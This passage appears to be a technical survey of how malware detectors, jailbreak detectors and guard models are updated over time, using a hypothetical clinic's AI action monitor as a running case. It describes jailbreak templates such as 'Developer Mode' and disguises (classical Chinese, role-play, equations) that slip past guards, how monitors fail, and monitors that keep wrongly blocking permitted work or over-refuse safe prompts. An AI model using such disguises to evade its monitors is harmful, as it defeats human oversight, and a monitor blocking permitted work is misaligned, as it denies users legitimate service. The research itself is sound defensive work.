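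To reduce regressions further, they added a penalty for changing the old model's outputs, with extra weight where the old model was right:

$$\lambda\sum_i\Big(\alpha+\beta\,\mathbb{1}\big[f_{\text{old}}(x_i)=y_i\big]\Big)\,\tfrac{1}{2}\big\lVert f(x_i)-f_{\text{old}}(x_i)\big\rVert^2$$

In the last factor, $f(x_i)$ means the model's raw output scores. The paper sets $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, so a correct old verdict gets a weight of 1.5 and a wrong one gets 1.

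With synaptic intelligence on ELSA, the penalty cut the negative flip rate for malware from 3.40% to 1.19%. Recall, the share of malware caught, fell only from 83.9% to 83.1%, while precision rose from 85.9% to 90.2%. The tradeoff was worse on TESSERACT, a larger Android dataset, where the flip rate fell from 2.92% to 1.75% and recall fell from 85.0% to 81.2%. It was worst for a deeper network trained on ELSA, where the flip rate fell from 7.08% to 3.35% but recall fell from 76.3% to 63.9%.

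That last detector was more consistent but missed far more malware. A detector can't regress on a threat it never caught, so an operator should always look at the negative flip rate together with the false negative rate.

The negative flip rate handles label changes better than the standard forgetting measure. If the clinics relabel their test cases after the patch, releasing the converter counts as a positive flip, but losing the privacy rule still counts as a negative flip. The clinics can also calculate the rate separately for each correction.

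The penalty handles label changes less well, because $\alpha$ also preserves old verdicts that are now wrong. Suppose the old monitor gave "block" a probability of 0.98 for a converter call that now has the label "allow". With $\lambda=1$ and $\alpha=1$, the combined loss is lowest when the probability of "block" is still 0.89. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 would remove the penalty from such cases and keep it on verdicts that are still correct. In the Android tests, lowering $\alpha$ led to more regressions but a better F1 score. That might be a good trade for a monitor whose rules change, as long as the new labels are reliable, which Ghiani and colleagues assume.

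### Updating with few labels

An analyst can review only about 80 programs a day, so labels are scarce. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) updates a detector using labels for 20% of the samples in the first months and then only 100 new labels a month.

For each unlabelled program, SEED looks for a labelled one with a similar internal representation and trains the detector to treat the two alike, skipping the program if nothing is close enough. SEED also chooses which programs the analyst should label. It chooses those most similar to programs already labelled, half of them close to known malware and half close to known harmless programs, because choosing the least similar ones had produced mostly harmless programs and biased the detector.

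Each detector's score is the area under its precision–recall curve on later months, where 1 is perfect. On BODMAS, a Windows dataset, SEED averaged 0.810, compared with 0.613 for an earlier method given the same share of labels. SEED also scored higher on AndroZoo, with 0.855 against 0.780. On APIGraph, the earlier method did slightly better, with 0.948 against 0.930. These are averages of only three runs.

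Matching similar cases is riskier for an alignment monitor because one detail can reverse the verdict. A converter call with a patient chart attached may look much like a call without one. After the patch, an unlabelled call would probably match a blocked call from February, and training would then push the monitor toward blocking the new call.

Every month, SEED adds a group of harmless samples and a group of malicious ones to its buffer, and it never removes any. This makes wrong labels harmful, because the detector trains on them again and again. Amalapuram and colleagues tested this on APIGraph with 5% of the early samples labelled. When they flipped 40% of labels, the detector's score on later malware fell from about 0.9 to 0.359. When new samples waited a month before entering the buffer, the score recovered to 0.893.

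The delay works because antivirus scanners often correct their verdicts in the weeks after a program first appears. The experiment assumes that these corrections have been made by the time a sample enters the buffer, so it mainly measures the damage from rehearsing wrong labels and doesn't establish how long to wait. Waiting wouldn't have helped with the converter, because "block" was the right label for three months before it became wrong.

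### Relabelling or deleting old entries

Malware researchers give detectors credit for remembering old samples but hardly test whether they can change a verdict. Each sample is a complete program, so removing the malicious code creates a new sample with its own label, while the old one is still malicious. A converter call, by contrast, looks the same to the clinics' monitor before and after the patch.

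Ghiani and colleagues acknowledge that old verdicts may not be worth protecting where malware quickly becomes obsolete. But obsolete malware in the buffer only wastes space, while a stored correction that blocks behavior now allowed causes false positives. The malware results are therefore good evidence that rehearsal can protect lasting constraints, but almost no evidence about removing outdated corrections. When Jang and colleagues tested facts that had changed, rehearsal slowed updating.

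Some work on rehearsal addresses changing labels. *Class-Incremental Experience Replay for Continual Learning under Concept Drift* (2021) points out that most methods assume a stored example's class can't change. But in a recommendation system, a user's preferences can change and make stored examples wrong.

*Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (2025) proposes refreshing the buffer when a statistical test detects that a class has changed. The system replaces all the stored examples of that class with recent ones. This would be dangerous for the clinics' monitor, which has only two classes. If the test detected a change in "block", the system would delete the privacy examples along with the converter calls. The replacements would come from recent blocked actions, which include perhaps two leaks a month.

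The clinics need to find entries by correction rather than by class, so each entry should record which correction it belongs to, when someone added it, and under what conditions the label holds. With a note such as "until the vendor patches the converter", someone could find all 20 entries in May with one search.

Deleting those entries doesn't change the monitor's weights, so the monitor still needs new examples labelled "allow". Relabelling the entries supplies some of these immediately, but someone has to check each entry for calls that must stay blocked.

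The clinics would also have to change the labels in the full log if, like MADAR, they draw a new buffer from it before each update. If they store the old monitor's outputs with the examples, as in the rehearsal method Alssum and colleagues tested, they must also discard the outputs for the converter calls. Some systems save space by storing a network's internal activations instead of the original inputs. People can't read these activations, so each one needs a link to the case it came from.

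## A jailbreak detector retrained every week on its own labels

The malware detectors needed people to label at least some of the new samples. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector without human labels after the first month. The detector labels each week's prompts itself and then trains on those labels. It missed almost no jailbreaks in their data. The prompts in that data drifted over time, but the researchers assumed that the correct label for a given prompt did not change.

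The team studied general-purpose jailbreaks, which are templates that can make a chatbot answer many different harmful requests. One popular template tells the chatbot to act as if it were in "Developer Mode".

### Ten months of prompts

The dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless requests come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the team checked them by hand. To simulate the other 3,000, the team took 76 templates from a website where users voted on jailbreaks and drew ten a day, favouring templates that had many votes or were gaining them quickly. They then inserted a different harmful request into nearly every jailbreak.

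The team fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the first month of data and then froze it. Over the next nine months, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Its confidence on jailbreaks fell gradually, so in most weeks it could still detect nearly all of them.

The simulation may make the drift look gentler than it is. Each template appears about 40 times on average, so catching it once can help the detector many more times. The team also assumed that votes changed at a constant rate between snapshots of the website, which smooths out changes in popularity. Real jailbreaks do spread by copying, but the team assumed that attackers neither know about the detector nor try to evade it.

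### How self-training works

Training a classifier on its own predictions is called self-training. Here it has four steps:

1. People label every prompt from the first month, and the team trains a classifier on them.
2. The classifier labels every prompt that arrives the following week.
3. The team adds those prompts to the training set and treats the labels as correct.
4. The team trains a new classifier on everything collected so far, uses it for the next week, and returns to step 2.

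The detector can learn from its own labels even though it already predicts them. Suppose a new jailbreak shares half its wording with an old one. The detector labels the whole prompt a jailbreak because of the familiar half. Training on that label can then lead it to associate the other half with jailbreaks too, so it may catch a later jailbreak that contains only the new wording.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the frozen detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks and the self-trained one missed 0.3%. Of the roughly 3,500 jailbreaks after the first month, the frozen detector missed about 150 and the self-trained one missed about 10. A detector retrained every week on correct human labels for every prompt also missed 0.3%. The team repeated this comparison ten times, and the results for the two retrained detectors barely varied.

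The thresholds in these results are harder to reproduce in practice. Finding the threshold that gives a false positive rate of exactly 0.1% requires correct labels for the harmless prompts, and an operator relying on self-labels doesn't have them.

### What the detector keeps from earlier weeks

The training set keeps every earlier prompt, which amounts to rehearsal with an unlimited buffer. It grows every week, and Piet and colleagues acknowledge that this could become too expensive over several years. The clinics would add about 50,000 actions a week to theirs.

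The paper describes training "a new classifier" each week but doesn't specify whether training starts from the original Llama model or from the previous week's weights. The starting point probably makes little difference to forgetting, because the old prompts are still in the training set, but it matters more for removing a mistake. Correcting the stored labels is enough if training starts from the original model, but if it continues from last week's weights, the mistake is in those weights as well as the labels.

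The experiments don't measure forgetting directly, because each week's classifier makes predictions only for the following week. Forgetting a template that disappeared in April therefore doesn't affect December's results. The experiments test whether a detector can follow input drift, but they provide little evidence about whether it retains a lasting constraint that rarely applies.

### When self-labels fail

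The team also varied the amount of initial data, the time between updates, the share of new data used, and the model. The table shows false negative rates at a false positive rate of 1%. Except where noted, the detector started with a month of human labels and retrained weekly.

| Set-up | Never retrained | Retrained on correct labels | Retrained on self-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
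| One week of initial labels | 2.0% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| One week of initial labels, monthly updates | 2.0% | 0.2% | 3.3% |
| One week of initial labels, updates every two months | 2.0% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Only the most uncertain half of the data | 2.0% | not tested | 2.2% |
| Only the most uncertain tenth | 2.0% | not tested | 3.2% |
| TinyLlama, a model a third of the size | 6.5% | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3 frozen, with only a final layer trained | 3.6% | 0.1% | 4.4% |

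Self-training did worse than the frozen detector in five of the seven variations, and marginally worse in a sixth. But the team ran each variation only once, and the frozen detector's results were uncertain by about two points even over ten runs, so most of those differences could be noise. The difference between retraining on self-labels and on correct labels is more convincing. Retraining on correct labels worked in every set-up where the team tried it, so the failures come from the labels and not from retraining itself.

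How often the detector needs to retrain depends on how good it is at the start. With a month of initial labels, monthly updates did as well as weekly ones on the last month of data, but with only one week of initial labels, the detector performed steadily worse as the gap between updates grew.

Training on only the uncertain prompts uses less data and keeps the prompts the detector can learn most from, but those are also the prompts it is most likely to mislabel. Elsewhere the paper describes self-training as using high-confidence predictions, although its main experiment used all predictions.

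Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, explain mathematically why small steps help. For linear classifiers, they prove that one round of self-training gives

$$L_{\text{new}}\le\frac{2}{1-\rho R}\,L_{\text{old}}+\alpha^*+O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

Here $L$ is a measure of error that also penalises correct verdicts with a narrow margin, $\alpha^*$ is the lowest error any allowed classifier could reach on the new data, and $n$ is the number of unlabelled examples. The furthest inputs of either class move between rounds is $\rho$, and the classifier is trained to keep a distance of $1/R$ between its boundary and the data. If inputs move half of that distance, the old error can grow fourfold in one round. If they move the whole distance, the bound no longer applies. Kumar and colleagues also construct a case where the error doubles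 every two rounds, even with unlimited data.

Malware detectors have had more trouble with self-labels. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) describes "self-poisoning", in which a detector trains on its own mistakes and becomes more confident in them. On two sets of Android apps, the paper's best self-trained detectors had F1 scores of 57.1% and 76.8%, while the best detectors retrained on correct labels scored 74.6% and 89.0%. An older self-training method ended up flagging 91.8% of the harmless programs in a Windows dataset.

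A few human labels helped much more. When people labelled the 50 most uncertain apps each month, one type of detector scored 81.3% and 88.7% on the two Android datasets. Adding self-labels raised those scores by less than one percentage point.

### A separate detector for new attacks

Self-training can't adapt to an attack that the detector doesn't recognise at all, because the detector labels the attack harmless and then trains on that label. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second detector, called active monitoring. It takes prompts that have already produced a harmful response, removes the harmful request, and tries the remaining template with ten other harmful requests. If the chatbot's answers cover at least five different kinds of harm, active monitoring labels the template a jailbreak.

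The team tested both detectors on two kinds of computer-generated attack that were absent from the dataset. Among attacks that produced a harmful response, active monitoring caught 79% of one kind and 51% of the other, compared with 14% and 10% for the self-trained detector. Analysts could check what active monitoring finds and add confirmed jailbreaks to the training set. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) automates a similar step by storing jailbreaks that its input check missed but its output check caught.

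Both systems supply new examples of things to block. Neither looks for blocks that are no longer needed.

### The assumption that labels never change

Piet and colleagues explicitly assume that prompts and the share of jailbreaks among them may change, but that $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of a label given a prompt, stays fixed. This is reasonable for a prompt that asks for malware. It is less reliable for jailbreaks, because their detector only has to block attempts that work and may label failed attempts either way. Whether an attempt works depends on the chatbot, which they also hold fixed.

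Correct labels can become wrong when people revise the rules. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 50,000 posts from the social network Xiaohongshu to test moderation of hostility between men and women. A policy change altered the labels of 10,000 posts. They built the collection to study policy changes, so one in five may not be typical, but even a much smaller share would matter for a monitor that trains on its own verdicts.

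Suppose the clinics retrain their monitor this way. It checks about 1,000 ordinary converter calls a week. The vendor patches the converter 13 weeks after the security team's correction. By then, the training set holds about 13,000 calls labelled "block", and every label was correct when the monitor assigned it.

In the first week after the patch, another 1,000 calls arrive. They look just like the old ones, so the monitor labels them "block", blocks them, and trains on them. Four weeks after the patch, the training set holds 17,000 converter calls labelled "block" and none labelled "allow".

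If staff now overturn 100 of those blocks, the probability of "block" that minimizes the monitor's cross-entropy is 16,900/17,000, or 99.4%. Even if someone relabelled every call since the patch, the 13,000 older calls would keep the probability at 76%. With correct human labels every week, there would be as many "allow" labels as "block" labels after 13 weeks, and the monitor would then start to allow the converter, which it would never do if it were retrained only on its own labels.

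The monitor's own statistics would look excellent throughout. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) produced a similar loop with a 7-billion-parameter language model. They first trained it on wrong answers to mathematics questions about percentages, fractions and ratios. From then on, the model's own answers helped decide whether it would next train on the right or the wrong answer to each question. After 1,700 steps, the training loss had fallen from 0.246 to 0.022, normally a good sign, but accuracy on those questions had fallen from 67% to 13%.

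An alarm for input drift wouldn't help the clinics either, because the converter calls haven't changed. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes such an alarm for new kinds of attack. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) points out that nobody can detect a label change without labels if the inputs stay the same.

Training on its own labels can also make the monitor worse at enforcing the privacy rule. If it misses one of the month's two attempted leaks, perhaps because the agent attached a photograph, it adds that leak to the training set as "allow". Half of that month's evidence about the rule is then wrong, and every later update trains on the wrong label again.

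### Labels that would break the loop

The clinics need labels that don't come from the monitor, and for the right cases. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a model searching for the best region of a simulated landscape had settled on the wrong one. Five correct observations from near the better region fixed its ranking in all 19 runs, while ten observations from random places fixed it in none.

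A random audit of 100 of the clinics' actions would include about two converter calls and almost certainly no leaks. Choosing to review the cases the monitor is least sure about worked well for malware, but here it would probably miss the converter calls, because months of self-labels have made the monitor very sure about them. Reviewing a few recent cases for each correction would be better.

Reviewers also need a way to find out whether a blocked call would have been harmless. Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, study systems that get outcome data only for the cases they accept. A bank, for example, never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan. They prove that such a system can wrongly reject one kind of case forever, however much other data it collects. Their remedy is to accept some cases the system would otherwise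 reject, when its predictions about them are uncertain enough.

The clinics could do this safely for the converter by running some blocked calls on an isolated copy of their servers. Successful runs there, together with the vendor's patch notice, would justify the label "allow". They shouldn't test blocked health records this way, because each real test would be a leak. The label for those cases comes from the privacy officer's rule, and it would stay the same however many emails caused no visible harm.

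When a written rule changes, the new labels have to come from people who know the new rule. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, describe a reference set that specialists label by hand. Each label is tied to a version of the policy, so it is possible to find the labels that a revision might have overturned. If the clinics tested their monitor on a set like this, the converter block would show up as false positives, even though the monitor agreed perfectly with its own labels.

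The clinics also have to deal with the 17,000 old labels, and *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) notes that relabelling existing data after a policy revision is often impractical. The clinics could instead delete the ordinary converter calls and add a smaller number of freshly checked ones. They should then retrain from the original model, or from a copy saved before February, because a monitor that still blocked the converter would add new calls to the training set with the same wrong label.

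## A commercial guard model updated through six rounds

Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, retrains its commercial guard model for each new threat, but only after people have confirmed the threat is real. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), which has been Sangfor's main way of updating the guard since April 2026. The guard has 1.7 billion parameters and labels single requests or exchanges as harmful or harmless.

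In its first two months, SESG closed 14 of 15 new threats without engineers taking over. The paper follows six of them. Three disguise familiar harmful requests in new ways, by writing them in classical Chinese, as role-play, or as equations. The other three are kinds of content the guard had never learned to block: false claims about which country a territory belongs to, dangerous safety advice, and help with gambling. None of the six rounds removed a rule, so the results apply to constraints that are meant to last.

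### One round, from a missed threat to a new version

The gambling round began with requests for betting advice that the guard had let through. Sangfor mostly learns of such gaps from customers such as banks, but it also searches for them. It turns each conversation $x$ into an embedding $\phi(x)$ and measures the average distance to the ten nearest training examples, $N_{10}(x)$:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{x'\in N_{10}(x)}\big(1-\cos(\phi(x),\phi(x'))\big)$$

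A conversation counts as unusual if it scores above the 99th percentile of the training data's scores. When at least 30 unusual conversations form a cluster, Sangfor's analysts decide whether the cluster is a new harm, a harmless change in traffic, or noise.

After confirming a threat, the analysts describe what counts as harmful and attach at least 30 examples. For gambling, coaching someone to bet counts, but discussing gambling as a social problem doesn't. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. If the threat is a new way of disguising requests, the models work out rules for rewriting requests that way and apply them to plain ones from a pool of more than 100,000, so that the examples cover all ten of Sangfor's harm categories. Another component checks each label against the analysts' description and sends faulty examples back.

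Next, SESG rebalances the batch towards the deployed guard's errors. The guard classifies every example eight times. An example is "hard" if any verdict is wrong or the average confidence is 0.8 or lower, and SESG keeps all the hard ones. It also keeps some easy examples, half as many as the hard ones for the label that the guard handles better and a quarter as many for the other label.

The reported totals imply that the gambling batch had about 1,520 hard harmful examples and 560 hard harmless ones. SESG would then have added 380 easy harmful examples and 280 easy harmless ones, bringing the total to 2,740.

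SESG trains a new guard and tests it. If the F1 score on the new threat is below 90%, SESG generates new data. It deploys the guard if that score is at least 95% and the score on each earlier threat has dropped by no more than five points since the previous version. Otherwise the guard gets a second stage of training with GRPO, which here penalises missed threats more than false alarms. After two failures, people take over. This happened once, with an attack in a language that the data-writing models handle poorly.

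Analysts spend about two hours on a round. Generation takes five hours, checking three and training six, bringing the total to 16. When SESG needs GRPO, that adds another eight. Updating the guard by hand took 40 to 90 hours per threat. Ming and colleagues count only two points where people act, confirming a threat and taking over a failed one, but they also mention a release review.

The 16 hours start when analysts begin confirming the threat, so they don't include the time it takes to notice it. At the clinics, 30 real leaks of health records would take 15 months to accumulate, so the privacy officer would have to write most of the examples.

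### What protects the earlier corrections

Each round retrains the base model on the examples kept from every round so far, a form of rehearsal in which none of those examples are later dropped. (One passage describes training as starting from the deployed version, but the detailed method and the results section both give the base model as the starting point.) The original training set of about 200,000 records was probably included too, since the guard could hardly have kept its general ability without it, although the paper doesn't state this. If so, each new threat would make up only about 1% of the training data.

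The table shows each version's F1 score on each threat, in percent. Bold marks the threats that a version had trained on.

| Version | Classical Chinese | Territorial claims | Dangerous advice | Gambling | Role-play | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | 72.7 | 21.6 | 61.0 | 52.4 | 84.1 | 58.0 |
| v1 | **96.7** | 24.6 | 71.3 | 58.1 | 86.8 | 57.4 |
| v2 | **96.1** | **99.0** | 70.0 | 55.5 | 84.8 | 62.9 |
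| v3 | **95.6** | **98.9** | **99.2** | 60.0 | 87.1 | 64.7 |
| v4 | **95.2** | **99.4** | **99.6** | **98.6** | 87.3 | 66.6 |
| v5 | **96.4** | **99.0** | **99.2** | **99.0** | **98.4** | 68.7 |
| v6 | **96.2** | **99.1** | **99.2** | **98.2** | **97.9** | **97.0** |
| Best of eight static guards | 93.4 | 27.1 | 88.8 | 84.2 | 86.6 | 78.4 |

By the standard measure of forgetting, v6 had lost an average of only 0.5 points on the five earlier threats. Full retraining is practical for Sangfor because the guard is small enough to train in six hours on eight graphics processors.

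The scores above 95 on the newest threat call for some caution, because Sangfor seems to use the same test sets to decide which versions to deploy. If so, the scores are high partly because a version that scored lower might not have been deployed and so would not appear in the table.

F1 can also hide changes in the false negative rate. As an extra test, the team reproduced 500 classical-Chinese attacks from a published method. This set contains no harmless requests, so the false negative rate follows directly from the F1 score $F$, written as a fraction:

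$$\text{false negative rate}=\frac{2(1-F)}{2-F}$$

The guard missed 11% of these attacks at v1, 15% at v2, 5% at v3 and 11% at v6, even though every version was trained on the same classical-Chinese examples. Between v3 and v6, the false negative rate more than doubled, while F1 fell by only 3.3 points. The deployment rule would accept a drop of that size in a single round. The rule compares each version only with the one before, so small losses could add up.

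The team tracked general screening performance on six public benchmarks in Chinese and English. Average F1 rose from 85.3% at v0 to 86.8% at v6. The largest drop was on OpenAI's moderation set, where v4 scored 3.2 points below v0, but v6 recovered nearly all of that loss. The deployment rule does not include these benchmarks, so a loss of general ability would not automatically block a release.

### How much better than static guards?

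The static guards ranged from 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, and v6 beat all of them on all six threats. But the labels follow Sangfor's rules, which reflect Chinese content law, and each static guard ran with its own standard prompt. One example labeled harmful asks about hot pot on the false premise that Chongqing belongs to South Korea. A guard with no rule against such claims will allow it, but isn't a worse guard for doing so.

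The published attacks are a fairer comparison because they disguise requests that most guards would otherwise block. On the classical-Chinese attacks, v6 scored 94.0% and the best static guard 79.4%. The best static guard led slightly on role-play attacks, 97.8% to 97.1%, and v6 led slightly on attacks written in formal logic, 92.4% to 91.4%. SESG's clearest advantage is therefore on rules and disguises that other companies haven't trained for.

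The method works with different base models. Ming and colleagues repeated all six rounds with three other models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and each finished above 95% on every threat.

### Why each fix comes with harmless examples

Suppose the gambling batch contained 2,000 harmful requests about gambling, and its harmless requests were about cooking and travel. The guard could get every example right by blocking anything that mentions gambling. It would then block a bank employee's question about how to spot illegal betting payments.

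If the batch also has $m$ harmless requests about gambling, the share of gambling requests that are harmful is

$$\frac{2{,}000}{2{,}000+m}$$

With $m=0$, the guard can decide from the topic alone. With $m=2{,}000$, the share is one half, so the topic doesn't help and the guard has to learn to tell a request for betting advice from one about fraud. SESG therefore takes all the harmless examples for a new kind of content from the same subject. For example, it pairs advice to switch on an extractor fan during a gas leak, which can ignite the gas, with advice to open the windows and leave. For a new disguise, 20–30% of the harmless examples are near misses, and most of the rest are ordinary requests in the same disguise.

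Ming and colleagues didn't test SESG without these examples. The best evidence on leaving them out comes from *Safety for Whom?* (2026), in which López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues trained a chat model to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. Training on refusals alone raised the model's refusal rate on manipulative requests from 9% to 85%, but it also raised the rate on the safe but dangerous-sounding prompts in XSTest from 2% to 74%.

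In a separate comparison, they added about 5,000 harmless political prompts, each closely matched to a harmful one. On 1,539 new pairs, wrongful refusals fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while correct refusals fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. The model wrongly refused about 440 fewer requests and answered 64 more harmful ones. A chat company might welcome this tradeoff. For the clinics' privacy rule, the same drop in correct refusals would raise the false negative rate by half, so the clinics should test both the harmless and the harmful prompt in each pair after an update.

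SESG's role-play round mostly corrected over-blocking. The original guard caught 97% of harmful role-play requests, but it also blocked 67% of the harmless ones in the test set. After the round, it caught 98% of the harmful requests and blocked fewer than 2% of the harmless ones. Sangfor's rules had always allowed the harmless requests, so the round fixed an old mistake rather than teaching the guard a changed rule.

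### Testing the rebalancing and the extra training

Ming and colleagues tried several ways of choosing examples for two rounds. Each cell shows the false negative rate, then the false positive rate.

| Training examples for the new threat | Gambling | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| None (v0) | 57.4%, 17.8% | 2.6%, 66.9% |
| All 4,000 | 3.1%, 2.0% | 2.4%, 1.4% |
| Hard examples only | 10.1%, 8.8% | 10.6%, 3.1% |
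| More easy examples for the label handled worse | 3.4%, 8.0% | 4.7%, 1.4% |
| SESG's choice | 1.1%, 1.5% | 2.3%, 1.7% |

Training only on cases the guard got wrong or was uncertain about worked badly. An operator who collects only overturned verdicts should therefore add some cases that the monitor already gets right. The paper reports that dropping the easy examples lowered F1 by eight to nine points in both rounds. For role-play, however, the error rates and test set size imply an F1 of about 93.6%, not the printed 89.4%, which makes the loss about five points.

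Training on the examples SESG selected made the guard model barely more accurate than training on the whole batch. In the gambling test, the model caught seven more of 357 harmful requests and wrongly blocked two fewer of 399 harmless ones. SESG's main benefit is a smaller training set, which matters more as threats accumulate.

GRPO ran in two of the six rounds. It raised the classical-Chinese score at v1 from 92.7% to 96.7% and the role-play score at v5 from 93.5% to 98.4%. At v5 it also raised the scores on all four earlier threats, because it trains on the accumulated data. But the score on equations, which the guard hadn't yet learned, fell from 73.2% to 68.7%.

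### What starts an update

SESG's triggers look for threats that the guard misses, and the paper describes no trigger for removing a category that is no longer forbidden. *GuardrailAgent* also looks only for new threats. Besides storing missed attacks, it searches weekly or monthly for new jailbreak collections and research papers.

Uber updates its guard model in response to a wider range of events. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the guard, which protects customer-facing agents and reads lists of allowed and blocked requests. New agent functions, new attacks, changes in traffic and confirmed errors, including wrongful blocks, can all prompt a revision. A new function can make a previously blocked request acceptable, so this process does respond to some label changes. A person must approve each new version, which first runs on live traffic without affecting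 users. If a limited rollout then goes badly, Uber restores the old version.

Even this process could overlook the clinics' converter, because the patch adds no function and leaves the traffic unchanged. To find errors in unlabelled traffic, Uber has a stronger model judge each case against the same written boundaries, so the judge would agree with an outdated block. Uber's reviewers also check a sample of cases where the judge and the guard agree, and a reviewer who knew about the patch might spot the problem there.

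### Retiring a category

Suppose the clinics used SESG and had added the converter block in a February round. After that round, the automatic search would ignore ordinary converter calls because their novelty scores would be close to zero.

If someone started a round by hand, SESG's checker would reject the new "allow" examples as mislabelled, because SESG reuses its checking instructions when a scenario returns. Any examples that got through would join a training set that still contained February's "block" examples. If the guard learned to allow the converter anyway, its score on February's test set would fall sharply. The deployment rule would treat this as forgetting and send the guard to GRPO, which would train it on the old labels again.

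A different kind of pair can teach a guard to change its verdict when the rule changes. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, trained image guards that read a policy along with each image. Their pairs show the same image under two policies, one that forbids it and one that allows it. If $s_{\text{forbid}}$ and $s_{\text{allow}}$ are the guard's scores for "block" under the two policies, part of the training loss is

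$$\max\big(0,\;m-(s_{\text{forbid}}-s_{\text{allow}})\big)$$

Training penalizes the guard until the first score exceeds the second by a margin $m$. Their larger model averaged 72.1 out of 100 on a measure of whether guards change their verdict correctly, while Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6. The larger model was less accurate on policies unlike those in its training, at 70% against 86%. SESG's guard doesn't read a changing policy when it gives its verdict, so the clinics couldn't use such pairs with it directly.

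The clinics could instead remove the February round, because SESG keeps examples by round and retrains from the base model. They would delete February's training examples, test cases and checking instructions, but keep the converter calls that send patient charts outside. One training run would then produce a guard without the converter block but with every other correction, including later ones. As with certified unlearning, this is enough only if the guard allowed ordinary converter calls before February.

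Somebody still has to start the removal. The clinics could adapt SESG's threshold and review a correction whenever staff overturn 30 of its blocks. At 200 converter calls a day, the monitor would produce 30 blocks in a morning, but staff would have to examine them and know about the patch to overturn them.

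## Corrections stored in separate parameters

With SESG, removing a correction requires retraining the guard without it. Parameter isolation makes removal easier by giving each correction, or small group of corrections, its own parameters, which an operator can switch off when the correction is out of date.

One approach divides a fixed network among tasks. PackNet, described in *A continual learning survey* (2019), trains each new task on the weights not yet assigned to earlier tasks. It then removes the smallest of those weights, retrains the rest and freezes them. The free weights eventually run out. The network also needs the identity of the current task, and *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) notes that these methods usually need a source outside the model to provide it. A benchmark can provide that label, but a monitor has to work out from the next email itself whether January's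 privacy correction applies.

### How GRACE finds the right correction

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan et al., 2022) describes a method, GRACE, that stores corrections in a list of entries at one layer of the model and leaves the trained weights unchanged. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the input the layer received when the model made the mistake. The value replaces the layer's output, and GRACE trains it until the model gives the right answer. The radius sets how close a new input to the layer must be to the key for the correction to apply.

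Let $h$ be the state that reaches the layer for a new input, $f$ the original layer, and $k$ the key nearest to $h$, with value $v$ and radius $\epsilon$. The layer's output is

$$\begin{cases} v & \text{if } \lVert h-k\rVert<\epsilon\\ f(h) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This example uses two dimensions, though real states have hundreds or thousands. Suppose the clinics' original monitor allowed both the January leak and the February converter call. The clinics now have a privacy entry with its key at (1, 1) and a converter entry with its key at (4, 1). Both have a radius of 1, and both lead to "block".

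An email with a similar leak is at (1.3, 1.4). Its distance from the privacy key is $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.4^2}=0.5$, so the stored value applies and the monitor blocks the email. The agent then tries to send a photograph of a patient's chart, which is at (1, 3.5), 2.5 from the privacy key and 3.9 from the converter key. Neither entry applies, so the original monitor handles the request and allows the photograph to be sent.

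### Adding, widening and splitting entries

When someone corrects a mistake, GRACE measures the distance from the new case to the nearest key. If that distance is greater than the key's radius plus the default radius (1 in this example), GRACE adds a new entry. If the case is closer and has the same label, it adds the default radius to the existing entry's radius. If the case is closer but the labels differ, it adds a new entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys.

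Suppose the clinics make three more corrections in this order:

| Corrected case | Position | Distance to nearest key | Right label | What GRACE does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a patient's chart | (1, 3.5) | 2.5 | block | Adds an entry with radius 1 |
| Health records pasted into an email | (2.2, 1.9) | 1.5 | block | Widens the privacy entry to radius 2 |
| Anonymised table, wrongly blocked | (1, −0.6) | 1.6 | allow | Adds an entry and sets both radii to 0.8 |

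The correction about the anonymised table undoes the one about pasted records. Those records are at a distance of 1.5 from the privacy key, whose radius is now only 0.8, so the monitor would let them out again. *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, 2024) reports that GRACE loses some edits this way when entries overlap. Separate storage stops new training from overwriting a correction's value, but a neighbouring correction can still shrink the area where the earlier one applies.

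Widening causes a different problem for monitors. GRACE merges nearby cases that share a label, which is sensible for factual questions because similar questions with the same answer are usually about the same fact. But a monitor has only two labels, so a durable constraint and a temporary fix can easily end up in one entry. For example, an attempt to send a patient's chart outside through the converter might land close to the converter key. The converter entry would block it, so nobody would notice that it needed its own correction, and deleting the entry in May would allow the chart to be sent. The clinics should therefore widen an entry only for cases that belong to the same correction, and test the chart case before deleting any entry.

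### Supreme Court documents whose categories changed

Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE on a classifier that sorts US Supreme Court documents by topic, in one of the few updating experiments where labels change. They trained BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, on about 7,400 documents from 1946 to 1982. The categorisation rules shifted over the years, and the team exaggerated the shift by merging some categories in the training data. They relabelled First Amendment and due process cases as civil rights, and union cases as economic activity. The later documents kept the separate categories.

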